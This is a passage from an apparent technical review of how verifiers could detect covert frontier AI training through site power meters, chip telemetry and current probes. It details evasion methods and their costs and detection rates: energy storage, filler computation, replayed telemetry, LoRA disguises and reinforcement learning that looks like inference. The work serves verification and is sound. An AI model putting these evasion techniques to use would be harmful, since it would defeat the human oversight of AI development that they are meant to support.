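A meter that averages power over a full second can't show a one-second cycle, because the high and low parts cancel. Existing equipment may be too slow to detect such a cycle. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's system for collecting power readings polls even critical devices every three seconds at best, so the verifier would probably need to install its own meter.

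Equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. In the simulation, halving the power swing near the cadence had almost no effect on detection, but removing 90% or more of the swing at the worst frequencies cut detection to between 45% and 63%.

### Disguises that change the training schedule

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of changing the schedule to hide the cadence. The table shows the most that each kind of change hid from the detector.

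| Disguise | Five-minute windows hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of widely varying size, same average | 73% | 93% more computing |
| Rare, very large steps | 55% | 267% more computing |
| Irregular pauses between steps | 24% | 159% more time |
| A drifting cadence | up to 3% | 356% more time at one setting |
| Five other changes | none | mostly not measured |

The two most successful disguises, the first two in the table, are versions of the same idea, which is to vary the amount of work in each step. The chips never sit idle, so the run processes as much text per hour as before. The cost is that the model learns less from the same text, because very large steps use data inefficiently. A standard formula gives the progress from one step as a share of the most that any step could achieve:

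progress = B / (B + N)

B is the amount of data in the step, and N measures how much the calculated corrections vary from one example to another. In the experiment, N was about 14 units. A step with 8 units of data makes 36% of the maximum progress, and one with 64 units makes 82%. The larger step uses eight times as much data for a little more than twice the progress.

To measure how much extra training is needed, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. With steps of widely varying size, the model was only as good as an ordinary one trained on about 207 million tokens, so it needed 93% more tokens to reach the same quality. With rare, very large steps, the equivalent was about 109 million tokens. Retuning the training settings reduced the 93% figure only to 81%.

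These overheads are uncertain for a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger. The formula is not very accurate even at small scale, since it predicted an overhead of 163% for the disguise whose actual overhead was 267%. It also implies that the overhead is lower when a run's ordinary steps are small compared with N, which an operator might be able to arrange. If the 93% overhead did hold for a frontier model, the reference run would take about 280 days instead of 145 on a tenth of the fleet, and about 70 instead of 36 on four tenths.

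### Watching for a whole day

A disguise that hides most five-minute windows may still fail over a day, because the verifier can add up weak evidence. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window with 5,000 simulated honest ones. If p is the share of honest windows that score at least as high, the verifier multiplies a running total by:

1 / (2√p)

A window in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, while a typical honest window multiplies it by 0.7. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. If honest windows are independent of one another, an honest site has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching that total, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest sites reached it within a day, which is consistent with that limit.

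The verifier caught 68% of the runs disguised with rare, very large steps within an hour and all of them within six hours. It caught fewer of the runs disguised with steps of widely varying size: 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the verifier watched.

Whether a run escaped detection depended largely on its cadence, which the simulation chose at random. An operator who knew the detector could aim for a cadence that is harder to detect, so 87% may be too optimistic. However, a more elaborate detector that considers every possible path caught 36% of the hardest windows, while the original caught 28% in the same test.

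Even so, an alarm within a day would leave the verifier about 144 days of the 145-day run to respond, compared with 115 if it had to wait until 3 million chip-days had gone missing. The verifier would still have to confirm that training had caused the alarm.

### Smoothing and energy storage

Honest operators have a good reason to remove regular swings in a data centre's power draw, because these can set off large oscillations in a grid if they match one of its natural frequencies. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the continent's grid, has raised concerns about this. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes possible connection rules that would limit how much a site's power may swing. In simulations by Ko and Zhu, reducing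 the swings at the data centre worked much better than damping them elsewhere on the grid.

An operator could hide the cadence of training by placing batteries or supercapacitors (which store less energy than batteries but charge and discharge faster) between the chips and the grid. These supply extra power while the chips calculate and recharge while the chips communicate, so a meter on the grid side records a flat load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a store large enough to do this, but they acknowledge that it would hide the cadence without slowing the training.

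Smoothing out these power swings takes little stored energy. Suppose the 100,000 converted chips draw 100 megawatts for two thirds of each second and 70 for the rest. To keep the draw steady, an energy store would have to supply 10 megawatts and then absorb 20, but it would need to hold only about 2 kilowatt-hours. If it lost a tenth of the energy passing through it, the extra electricity over 145 days would cost about $140,000 at $60 a megawatt-hour. The main expense is equipment that can handle 20 megawatts and last for about 12.5 million charging cycles. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that frequent cycling wears out batteries and that sites also need them for backup power. It proposes starting separate training jobs a few seconds apart instead, so that their swings partly cancel, but this would not smooth the swings of a single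 large run.

Kimpson and colleagues reply that the verifier can put a meter between the energy store and the chips, where the power still swings. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if each rack has its own store, the meters have to be much closer to the chips. *EasyRider* describes such a design, which spreads sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more.

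The layout of Meta's site shows how quickly the number of meters grows. The first two figures below follow from the layout Ardestani and colleagues describe, and the others are estimates based on the equipment's capacity.

| Where the verifier measures | Meters needed |
|---|---|
| Each building | 5 |
| Each main switchboard | 60 |
| Each panel that feeds a few racks | about 760 |
| Each rack of chips | about 2,300 |

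The verifier could measure a random sample of racks instead. As with inspections of chips, a sample of 44 would almost certainly include a converted rack if the operator had converted a tenth of the racks. The operator could keep the covert run off racks with meters, so the verifier would have to move the meters without warning.

Meta found a method that needs no storage, in which software gives the chips meaningless calculations during the pauses so that their power stays high. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses at the scale of a whole site and reduced performance by less than 3%. At that rate, the 145-day run would take at most four or five days longer. Filling a 30% dip that lasts a third of every step would use about 10 megawatts more, which would cost roughly $2 million in electricity over the whole run.

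By contrast, the detector in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues still caught every run in which the operator filled the pauses. The small training jobs around the run may partly explain this result. A run with its pauses filled draws steady power, so the weaker cadences of those jobs stand out more than they would against noisy inference. The two studies also measured different things, since Meta wanted to protect the grid and did not run a detector on the smoothed power.

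Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding a training run from a power meter is expensive. Meta's result suggests that this may be true only of disguises that change the training schedule. Moving the meter would not help against software that smooths the power inside the chips. The verifier would need finer measurements, such as those from a current probe on each chip's power supply. An agreement could restrict smoothing at monitored sites, but grid companies want data centres to smooth their power use.

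### Other work with a regular rhythm

An alarm shows that something on the site has a regular cycle, which may not be training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that leave no model trained:

- a complete training loop that discards its results
- the calculation of gradients alone
- a program unrelated to AI with a similar cycle
- an oscillating power controller
- customers' requests that arrive at regular intervals

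With each of three different classifiers, all using more information than the original detector, the verifier flagged all five loads in at least 97% of traces. More frequent readings would not solve this, because the loads can produce the same power pattern as training.

Some of these patterns could occur at a site with no covert training run. Servers that only read prompts may settle into a regular cycle under steady demand, and so may bulk jobs such as testing a model on thousands of questions. The power management of a single Nvidia A100 chip also produced an oscillation at about 0.3 to 0.45 cycles a second, although the oscillations of many chips would partly cancel.

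A verifier could list the known rhythms in each site's power draw and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. Making the list would require access to the site's hardware, and an operator who knew the listed frequencies could try to run training at one of them.

Permitted training causes a similar problem. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let a site train small models, and fine-tuning produces its own rhythm in the power draw. The detector doesn't show which job produced a signal or how much computing that job has done.

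The size of the swing gives a rough minimum for the number of chips, because no chip can reduce its power by more than it draws. At 1 kilowatt each, a swing of 30 megawatts needs at least 30,000 chips. At the reference speed and utilisation, that many chips would pass the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 23 hours. If swings this large continued for days, they would be hard to explain as a small, permitted run. A small swing would be weak evidence of a small run, because the operator might have smoothed the power draw.

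Training that does not synchronise at every step is harder to detect, and Kimpson and colleagues leave it out of their main test. In low-communication training, each group of chips keeps its own cadence, but the groups no longer pause together. If 100,000 chips worked in about 780 such groups that fell completely out of step, their combined power swing would shrink by a factor of about √780, or 28, from 30 megawatts to about 1. That is less than the estimated 3.8 megawatts of fluctuation from the rest of the fleet. A meter close to one group could still detect its cadence.

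An operator could also try to slow the cadence until it falls below the range the detector searches. This requires more data in each step, which eventually makes learning less efficient. The verifier could respond by searching lower frequencies.

### Total energy and the amount of computing

A meter also records how much energy a site uses, and every operation uses some energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computing a verifier could rule out from that total. It defines beta as the largest amount of hidden computing that the energy reading cannot rule out, divided by the amount the chips could do at peak speed in the declared number format.

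The difficulty is that operations use different amounts of energy. On an A100, operations in the experiments used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. The number format accounted for most of the difference. The values in the calculation changed the energy used by a factor of nearly two, while where the chip stored them changed it by only 4%. Voltage also affects energy use, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, but the experiments could not vary it.

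A simple case shows how this uncertainty leaves room for hidden work. Suppose a machine can perform 100 operations and the operator declares 50. The verifier knows only that each declared operation costs between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, so it has to accept any total up to 50 × 1.4 = 70. If the declared work really costs 1.0 unit per operation, it uses 50 units and leaves 20 spare. Hidden operations cost 0.8 units each, so the operator can perform 25 of them, a quarter of the machine's capacity, without arousing suspicion. As a formula, with overhead ignored:

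β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden = 0.5 × (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.8 = 0.25

Here h is the declared work as a share of capacity, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use.

Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. If the operator declared 80 operations, the formula would allow 40 hidden ones, but the machine would have room for only 20 more at the same speed. The worst case for the verifier is when declared work takes up two thirds of capacity and hidden work the remaining third.

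The full calculation adds overhead, the power a chip uses regardless of the work it does. In the experiments, the verifier had to allow for overhead varying over a range of 41 watts per chip. When the verifier had confirmed only the number format of the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues obtained a worst-case beta of 1.16. Beta can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. If the hidden work had to use the same 16-bit format as the declared work, beta would be 0.66.

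The figure of 1.16 assumes that the operator achieves the best value of every quantity at once, which may be impossible. A test on a real chip therefore compared pairs of ten-second runs that did the same declared work. One run in each pair did that work with less energy and used the energy saved for hidden calculations. The largest amount of hidden work that passed the energy check was 0.41 of capacity. The hidden work was 8-bit arithmetic rather than actual training, but the test shows that the gap exists in practice.

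Better information narrows the gap considerably. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case beta |
|---|---|
| It has confirmed the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| It has repeated the declared work on its own chips to measure the energy cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two AI workloads measured in the study | 0.071 |
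| The chips stay warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The last two rows rely on assumptions about what the operator is doing, which the verifier would not have checked. To get the value of 0.34, the verifier would also need to know how fast the operator ran its chips, because speed affects voltage and therefore energy. Kimpson and colleagues write that there is no deployable method for finding this out. Without one, repeating the work leaves beta at about 1.

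All of these values assume that the declared work actually ran. If the operator in the simple case had skipped its 50 declared operations, it could have used all 70 units of energy to perform 87 hidden operations. The verifier would need another way to rule this out, such as rerunning samples of the declared work and comparing the results.

The measurements come from one type of chip and rely on its built-in energy counter. A meter outside the building would also record cooling and electrical losses, which would make beta larger. The calculation does not yet cover a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to divide declared and hidden work among many chips.

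Even the lowest value would allow a large run. The reference fleet has a peak speed of 10²¹ FLOP per second. If its operator could hide 5.9% of that, the covert run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 98 days.

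## Sensors and activity counters at the chips

Batteries and unrelated jobs make readings from a site meter harder to interpret. Readings from individual chips avoid most of this problem and also show which chips are training, but they require much more from the operator. Either the chips must report their activity in a way the operator cannot falsify, or the operator must let the verifier attach sensors inside the racks.

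### Nine counters read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari took their nine readings from counters that Nvidia has built into its chips for years. The readings cover power, temperature, memory use, how busy the chip and its memory are, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. They do not reveal a model's weights or a customer's messages, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip.

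The two researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. They recorded training 867 times, and in 421 of those recordings they disguised it as something else. Another 352 recordings were of inference, and 185 were of other work such as cryptocurrency mining, scientific simulation and video rendering.

The classifier is a random forest, a program in which decision trees (here, 400) vote on the answer. For each 30-second window, it calculates 166 features, such as average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. It first determines whether the chip is doing AI work and then whether that work is training. The second step ignores absolute levels of power and memory use, so an operator cannot disguise training just by keeping those levels the same as on a serving chip.

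The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on recordings that were not used to build it. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

Changes over time matter because a single measurement can make other work look like training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. Prompt processing came especially close to training.

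A classifier may not need retraining for every new chip. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data and then tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%. But they tested only Nvidia hardware, and companies such as Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design.

### Disguises the classifier had not seen

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. It then recognised every disguise it had trained on. Because a real operator might invent a new disguise, they also ran a stricter test in which they trained the classifier on ordinary work and 19 of the families, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each family.

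The table gives some of the results. The second column is for a classifier trained without any examples of disguise, and the third is for one trained on other families of disguise but not the one in that row.

| Kind of disguise | Detected with no disguises seen | Detected with this family withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the chip's activity low | 11% | 59% |
| Steering activity towards a set level | 0% | 80% |
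| Using as little memory as possible | 18% | 98% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87% |
| Mixing the two across several chips | 87–94% | 99.6% |
| Full training, designed around the classifier | not tested | 87% |
| Training a few added weights, designed around the classifier | not tested | 43% |

In the last two rows, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader a copy of an earlier classifier. These disguises escaped that classifier up to 94% of the time. The researchers call this a disaster scenario, similar to a developer stealing the regulator's software. It may be less far-fetched under an international agreement, because a state that negotiates the monitoring system will want to know how it works. The verifier could still keep the trained classifier itself secret and change it often.

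The weakest result, 43%, involves low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. LoRA suits fine-tuning better than building a much more capable model from scratch, so it would be a limited substitute for the covert run in the reference case.

The classifier detected at least 99.6% of cases in all four families that spread training across several chips, even when it had not seen the family before. These were easy to detect because the chips had to exchange data as well as calculate, so the operator had more to disguise. The tests used machines with up to eight chips.

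Some disguises also left traces outside the chip. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but between 180 and 230 watts under four of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy. A verifier with both readings could catch some disguises that the chip's counters miss.

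### Protecting the counters from tampering

These results hold only if the operator cannot change the readings. A cloud customer usually cannot, because the provider controls the machine. An operator that owns the chips could replay readings recorded while the chips were serving customers, and no improvement to the classifier would prevent this deception from working.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a working system would need:

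- The monitoring software must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter.
- The hardware must sign each reading, with a safeguard against replaying old ones.
- The machine must check at startup that nobody has replaced the monitoring software or the classifier.

In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that verified monitoring firmware and tamper-resistant paths for reading the counters "do not yet exist". Firmware is the low-level software built into a device.

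Some of the parts exist. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how an Nvidia chip can prove its identity. The chip creates a key from a secret fixed in its hardware and measurements of its firmware, then uses the key to sign a report on its firmware and driver. Nvidia uses this kind of check in Fleet Intelligence, a service that collects power, temperature and other readings from an owner's chips. The service can run the check daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

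Fleet Intelligence was designed for owners who want to look after their own chips, so the owner installs the program that sends the readings. The signed check shows that a chip has genuine, unaltered firmware, but not whether the chip is training a model. A verifier could build on this check, but would also need signatures that cover the readings themselves.

Baker and colleagues propose going further, with certificates that describe a chip's work. When the operator loads a job, it would declare whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. Secure hardware would then support checks on that declaration. Baker and colleagues warn that hardware vendors' past attempts at related protections had exploitable flaws. An operator might also mix chips with and without the protection in one cluster.

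O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such hardware could also report how much computing a training run used and where the cluster was. They drew on a workshop of specialists and concluded that more research is needed on how to build it.

Another approach tries to avoid relying on trusted counters. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looks for signs of activity in the timing and memory behaviour of computations on the chip, assuming that both the chip and its host computer may be hostile. This could help show that a chip is busy, but many commercial chips are busy with lawful work. Kimpson and colleagues also object that such active tests run on hardware the verifier does not trust.

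### A current probe on the power cable

In a study published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current to a single Nvidia H200 without using the activity counters. They clamped a current probe, a coil of wire, around the chip's power cable. When the current changes, so does the magnetic field around the cable, and the coil detects that change.

The probe took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three forms of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip, for a total of 930 recordings of undisguised work. Their random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data.

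The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the chip's current when it updated the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't include. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip calculates less and draws less current.

A verifier could probably use a much slower and cheaper sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp still achieved 95% accuracy when they kept only about 38,000 readings a second. At two bytes per reading, 100,000 chips would produce about 7.6 gigabytes of data a second, compared with 2 terabytes at the full rate. Each probe could also analyse its own readings and send only the result.

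They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. As in the telemetry study, they tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. The detection figures are 95% ranges that reflect differences between the 17 models. The slowdowns were measured on four of the models and are relative to ordinary full fine-tuning.

| Disguise | Detected with no disguises seen | Detected with this one withheld | Training speed lost |
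|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling the work | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The last disguise worked best because the weight update took up only about 1% of the recording. The random forest classified the recording as a whole, so the update barely changed the recording's features. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a second test for a short, deep drop in current made up mostly of low frequencies. In the disguised LoRA recordings, the current typically fell briefly by about two thirds. The second test raised the detection rate from 48–88% to 98–100%.

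They set the second test's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their recordings of undisguised work. When they set the threshold using some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, it did add false alarms. The test also depends on one feature of the update, which an operator who knew about it would try to remove.

If the disguises slowed the reference run as much as they slowed training in the tests, training on a tenth of the fleet would take about 200 to 470 days instead of 145, and training on four tenths would take 50 to 117 days instead of 36. These figures are rough because the tests involved fine-tuning fairly small models on one chip.

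The verifier would also need access to the racks to install the probes, and probably a continuous presence on site to guard them. The H200 card in the experiment had its own power cable, but many chips in large clusters receive power through the board they are mounted on and would need a different sensor.

Sensors near the chip could measure clock speed as well as current. Kimpson and colleagues, who need the clock speed for their energy calculation, suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, because a circuit emits radio waves at the frequency at which it switches.

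### Learning the declared work instead

Both of these classifiers learn what training looks like and then search for it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) instead presents a detector that learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so nobody has to guess how an operator might disguise training.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* takes the opposite approach. Its detector learned only from training runs of Llama models, then recognised Qwen training as similar and inference as different. Such a detector could support an operator's claim that a chip was training. Kimpson's is better suited to finding a covert run, because a new disguise would have to make training resemble the declared work, not just differ from ordinary training.

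Kimpson also used a current probe on one H200, taking about 200,000 readings a second. He recorded 23.4 hours of work with a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector scores each five-second window of readings by how much it differs from the declared work. A new window starts every second, and the detector raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

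In the main test, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes during declared text generation. The detector found all 188 episodes, though an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. The median delay for episodes that set off a new alarm was 3.0 seconds.

He also tested training that ran alongside inference on the same chip, and training with irregular timing, added idle time or reduced power. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in each group, though some by a small margin. The hardest run to detect scored at least 0.658, compared with an alarm threshold of 0.629 and a top score of 0.68 for declared work.

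The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The detector raised none during the 29 minutes when the chip was generating text, but that is too short a period to show much. The true rate for a busy chip could plausibly be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour.

An alarm from this detector means only that the chip was doing something the operator had not declared. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did non-AI work, and it also flagged a training loop that discarded every update. Kimpson compares this to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent cause.

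### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector depends on its reference, a set of recordings that Kimpson splits into two parts. The detector learns what declared work looks like from the first part. The second part sets the alarm threshold at a level that only 5% of its windows exceed. Mistakes in either part can ruin the detector, but the verifier will notice only some of them.

If the verifier forgets to include one kind of declared work in the reference, the detector treats that work as suspicious. When Kimpson used a reference that contained only text generation, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure because nobody could overlook it.

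When he left idle time out of the first part but included it in the second, the detector scored the idle windows as highly unusual. Those scores raised the threshold to 0.786, which training no longer reached. The detector missed all 188 hidden episodes, but because it also raised no alarms on declared work, it appeared to be working perfectly.

A dishonest operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running some training while the verifier records the reference. If the training enters the first part of the recording, the detector learns to treat it as normal. If it enters the second part, it raises the threshold. Kimpson compares this to verifying a nuclear warhead against a known example, where inspectors first have to be sure the example is genuine. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and have some way to rule out training during it.

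The verifier can also test the detector on a sample of known training work. One such test would have exposed the detector that silently failed because of the idle recordings, since it flagged only 0.17% of the windows in such a sample, while the working detector flagged all of them.

But a detector can pass this test and still miss better-hidden training. When Kimpson added a little training to the recordings that set the threshold, the detector still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but none of the run that was hardest to distinguish from declared work. The sample should resemble the kind of hidden training the verifier is worried about, so the verifier still has to think about how training could be disguised.

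References can also go out of date. Kimpson's short references, each made from a single day, flagged 29% of text generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same recording. A reference made over several days was much more stable. Commercial operators often change their models and software, and every change could require a new recording.

### Comparing the three studies

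| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | nine GPU models, up to eight chips at once | one H200 | one H200 |
| Readings | nine counters, once a second | current, 10 million a second | current, 200,000 a second |
| Disguises | 20 families | four | five |
| Lowest detection of an unseen disguise | 43% | 48–88%, or 98–100% with the second test | 99.9% |
| Errors on honest work | 3.06% flagged as training | not separated from the 3% overall error | one alarm in 8.8 hours, mostly idle |
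| Access needed | protected counters | probes and guards on site | probes, guards and witnessed recordings |

Kimpson's detection figures are the highest, but his test left out the LoRA disguise that caused the most trouble in the other two studies, and the operator in his test did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The telemetry study has the most convincing variety of tests, with more hardware, more kinds of work and a determined evader, but it assumes the readings are accurate.

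Kimpson also trained Gargiulo and Kulp's method on their recordings and applied it to his own. The version trained with disguised examples caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every window of ordinary prompt processing. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely. His measuring equipment differed somewhat from theirs, which may explain part of these errors. The results still suggest that a classifier that performs well in one laboratory can perform badly on another operator's workloads, even with the same type of chip.

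### From single chips to a cluster

None of the three studies tested chips at close to the scale of a converted data hall. The largest test used eight chips, whereas a tenth of the reference fleet is 100,000 chips. Chips in a large run also spend time waiting for data from other machines, which changes their power use and activity.

Ordinary training will probably still be easy to detect at that scale. Chips in a large run still have to do the backward pass and update the weights, and the extra communication helped the classifier in the eight-chip tests. The verifier also does not need to recognise every chip. A detector that flags only 43% of the chips in a 100,000-chip run still flags 43,000. This assumes that it misses chips more or less at random, but a disguise that works on one chip may work on all of them.

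The false-alarm rates are much less certain. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not record chips serving many users at once, which may be what most chips in a commercial data centre do. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not text generation, and Kimpson served a single small model.

If a false-positive rate of 3% per run applied to a data centre where 100,000 chips each did one honest job, the verifier would see about 3,000 false alarms. If one chip really was training, the verifier would have to find it among those alarms.

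False alarms add up quickly if the verifier keeps repeating the test. The runs in the telemetry study lasted less than three minutes on average. If the verifier ran a new test every three minutes and errors were independent, 100,000 chips in honest use would produce about 1.4 million false alarms a day. Even at Kimpson's rate of one alarm every 8.8 hours, the same number of chips would produce about 270,000 a day.

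Because the verifier is looking for a large run, it can count flagged chips instead of investigating each one. If errors were independent, the number of false alarms among 100,000 honest chips would rarely differ from 3,000 by more than about 150. Converting even 1,000 of the chips would add about 960 flagged chips, putting the total well outside that range.

Counting also makes sampling possible, but the sample must be larger than the 44 chips that would be enough if inspections made no mistakes. At a 3% error rate, a sample of 44 would produce at least one false alarm about three quarters of the time when nobody was training. With 200 chips, the verifier would expect about six alarms at an honest site and 25 at a site that had converted a tenth of its chips, a large enough difference to act on.

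In practice, the errors would be correlated. A company runs the same software on thousands of chips, so a program that looks like training on one will probably look like training on all of them. If 30,000 chips were processing prompts and the classifier confused this with training, as it did in Kimpson's test, all 30,000 might be flagged every day, and counting the flagged chips would wrongly suggest that the site had been converted.

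The verifier could investigate the program behind such a group of alarms instead of the chips. It could ask the operator to run the program under supervision, then check whether the readings matched. Records from network taps could show whether the flagged chips were exchanging updates. If the program was harmless, the verifier could add it to the declared work and clear thousands of alarms at once, but it would have to make sure that the operator did not later hide training behind the same readings.

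## Training methods that look like serving customers

Chip-level detectors look for work that only training involves, mainly the backward pass and the weight update. In reinforcement learning, many chips only generate text, as they would for customers, while a smaller group updates the weights.

### How reinforcement learning divides the work

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, a stage called pre-training. They then refine it, often through reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. In maths and programming, software can often score the outputs by checking the answer or running the code.

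Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop that repeats throughout the run:

1. The generating chips receive a batch of problems and write several attempts at each.
2. A program, another model or a person scores the attempts.
3. The updating chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
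4. The generating chips receive the new weights and start on the next batch.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used 256 problems in each round and 16 attempts at each problem. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the update favours those four. If all succeed or all fail, the scores don't distinguish between the attempts, although generating them took just as much computation.

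### How much of the run is generation

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter (each weight) of the model, and training on a token takes about 6, by the count in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). Chips also use much less of their peak speed when they generate. If utilisation is 5% for generation and 40% for training, the chip time per token is:

generation: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units

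training: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 units

share spent generating: 40 ÷ 55 ≈ 73%

Of 100,000 converted chips, about 73,000 would generate text and 27,000 would update the weights. The share depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Utilisation in generation | Attempts used for training | Share of chip time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | all | 73% |
| 10% | all | 57% |
| 20% | all | 40% |
| 5% | one in four | 91% |

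The average utilisation in the main case is 8 ÷ 55, or 14.5%, which is within the 5 to 20% that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. Measurements of the share of time spent on generation fall on both sides of 73%. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% of the time in one set of training steps and 58% in another with longer answers, while earlier studies they cite found about 70% to over 90%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a maths model, and over 95% when the developers allowed longer answers. Generation time includes some waiting, because chips that finish early stand idle until the longest attempt ends.

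Scoring can add to the work that looks like inference. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) counts scoring separately from generation and updating, because a second model may have to read every attempt. The calculation above leaves scoring out.

This disguise slows training. At 14.5% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on a tenth of the reference fleet would take about 80 days instead of 29. The full reference run would take about 400 days instead of 145.

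### How much frontier training could take this form

An operator can make only the reinforcement learning part of training look like serving customers. Leading developers publish little about how large that part is, and Epoch AI describes the data on scaling it as thin.

Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that more computing for reinforcement learning is producing major gains in capability. They say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, the coding company Cursor used more computing for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. This is a second-hand report about one company, so it does not establish what share of computing typically goes to reinforcement learning.

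An experiment with very small models suggests that the best share of computing to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed amounts of computing between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. When the starting model was weak, more pre-training was the better use of computing.

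An operator that serves customers already has a strong starting model, so it could skip pre-training and spend the whole covert run on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would be a much less useful disguise for an operator that needed a new pre-trained model.

### Runs spread over many sites

The generating chips do not need fast links to one another, or even to be in the same country, because each can work on its own attempts. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using generating chips contributed by volunteers around the world. Each round, a central cluster updated the weights and sent the new ones to the volunteers, a 62-gigabyte transfer that took about 14 minutes on average.

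The central cluster rarely had to wait, because the volunteers could use weights that were up to two rounds old. While the cluster worked through one round of attempts, which took about 22 minutes, the volunteers received new weights and generated the next round. The volunteers did 4 to 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster.

The experiment is better evidence that the arrangement works than that it produces a much stronger model. The starting model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and its score on a 2024 maths test rose only from 76.6 to 78.8. *ECHO-2* (2026) later used a similar arrangement for models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with results comparable to those of strong conventional systems. All these models are much smaller than frontier models.

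Adding generating chips speeds up training only up to a point. *RLAX* (2025) kept the updating cluster at one size and expanded the generating cluster from a quarter of that size to double that size. The generating cluster produced eight times as much text, but training steps became only 3.6 times as fast because the updating chips could not keep up.

### Which signs remain

The table compares two ways of using 100,000 chips from the reference fleet. The traffic figures are for a model with 671 billion weights, assuming the generating chips receive new weights every 20 minutes.

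| Sign | Conventional training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chips doing the backward pass | 100,000 | about 27,000 |
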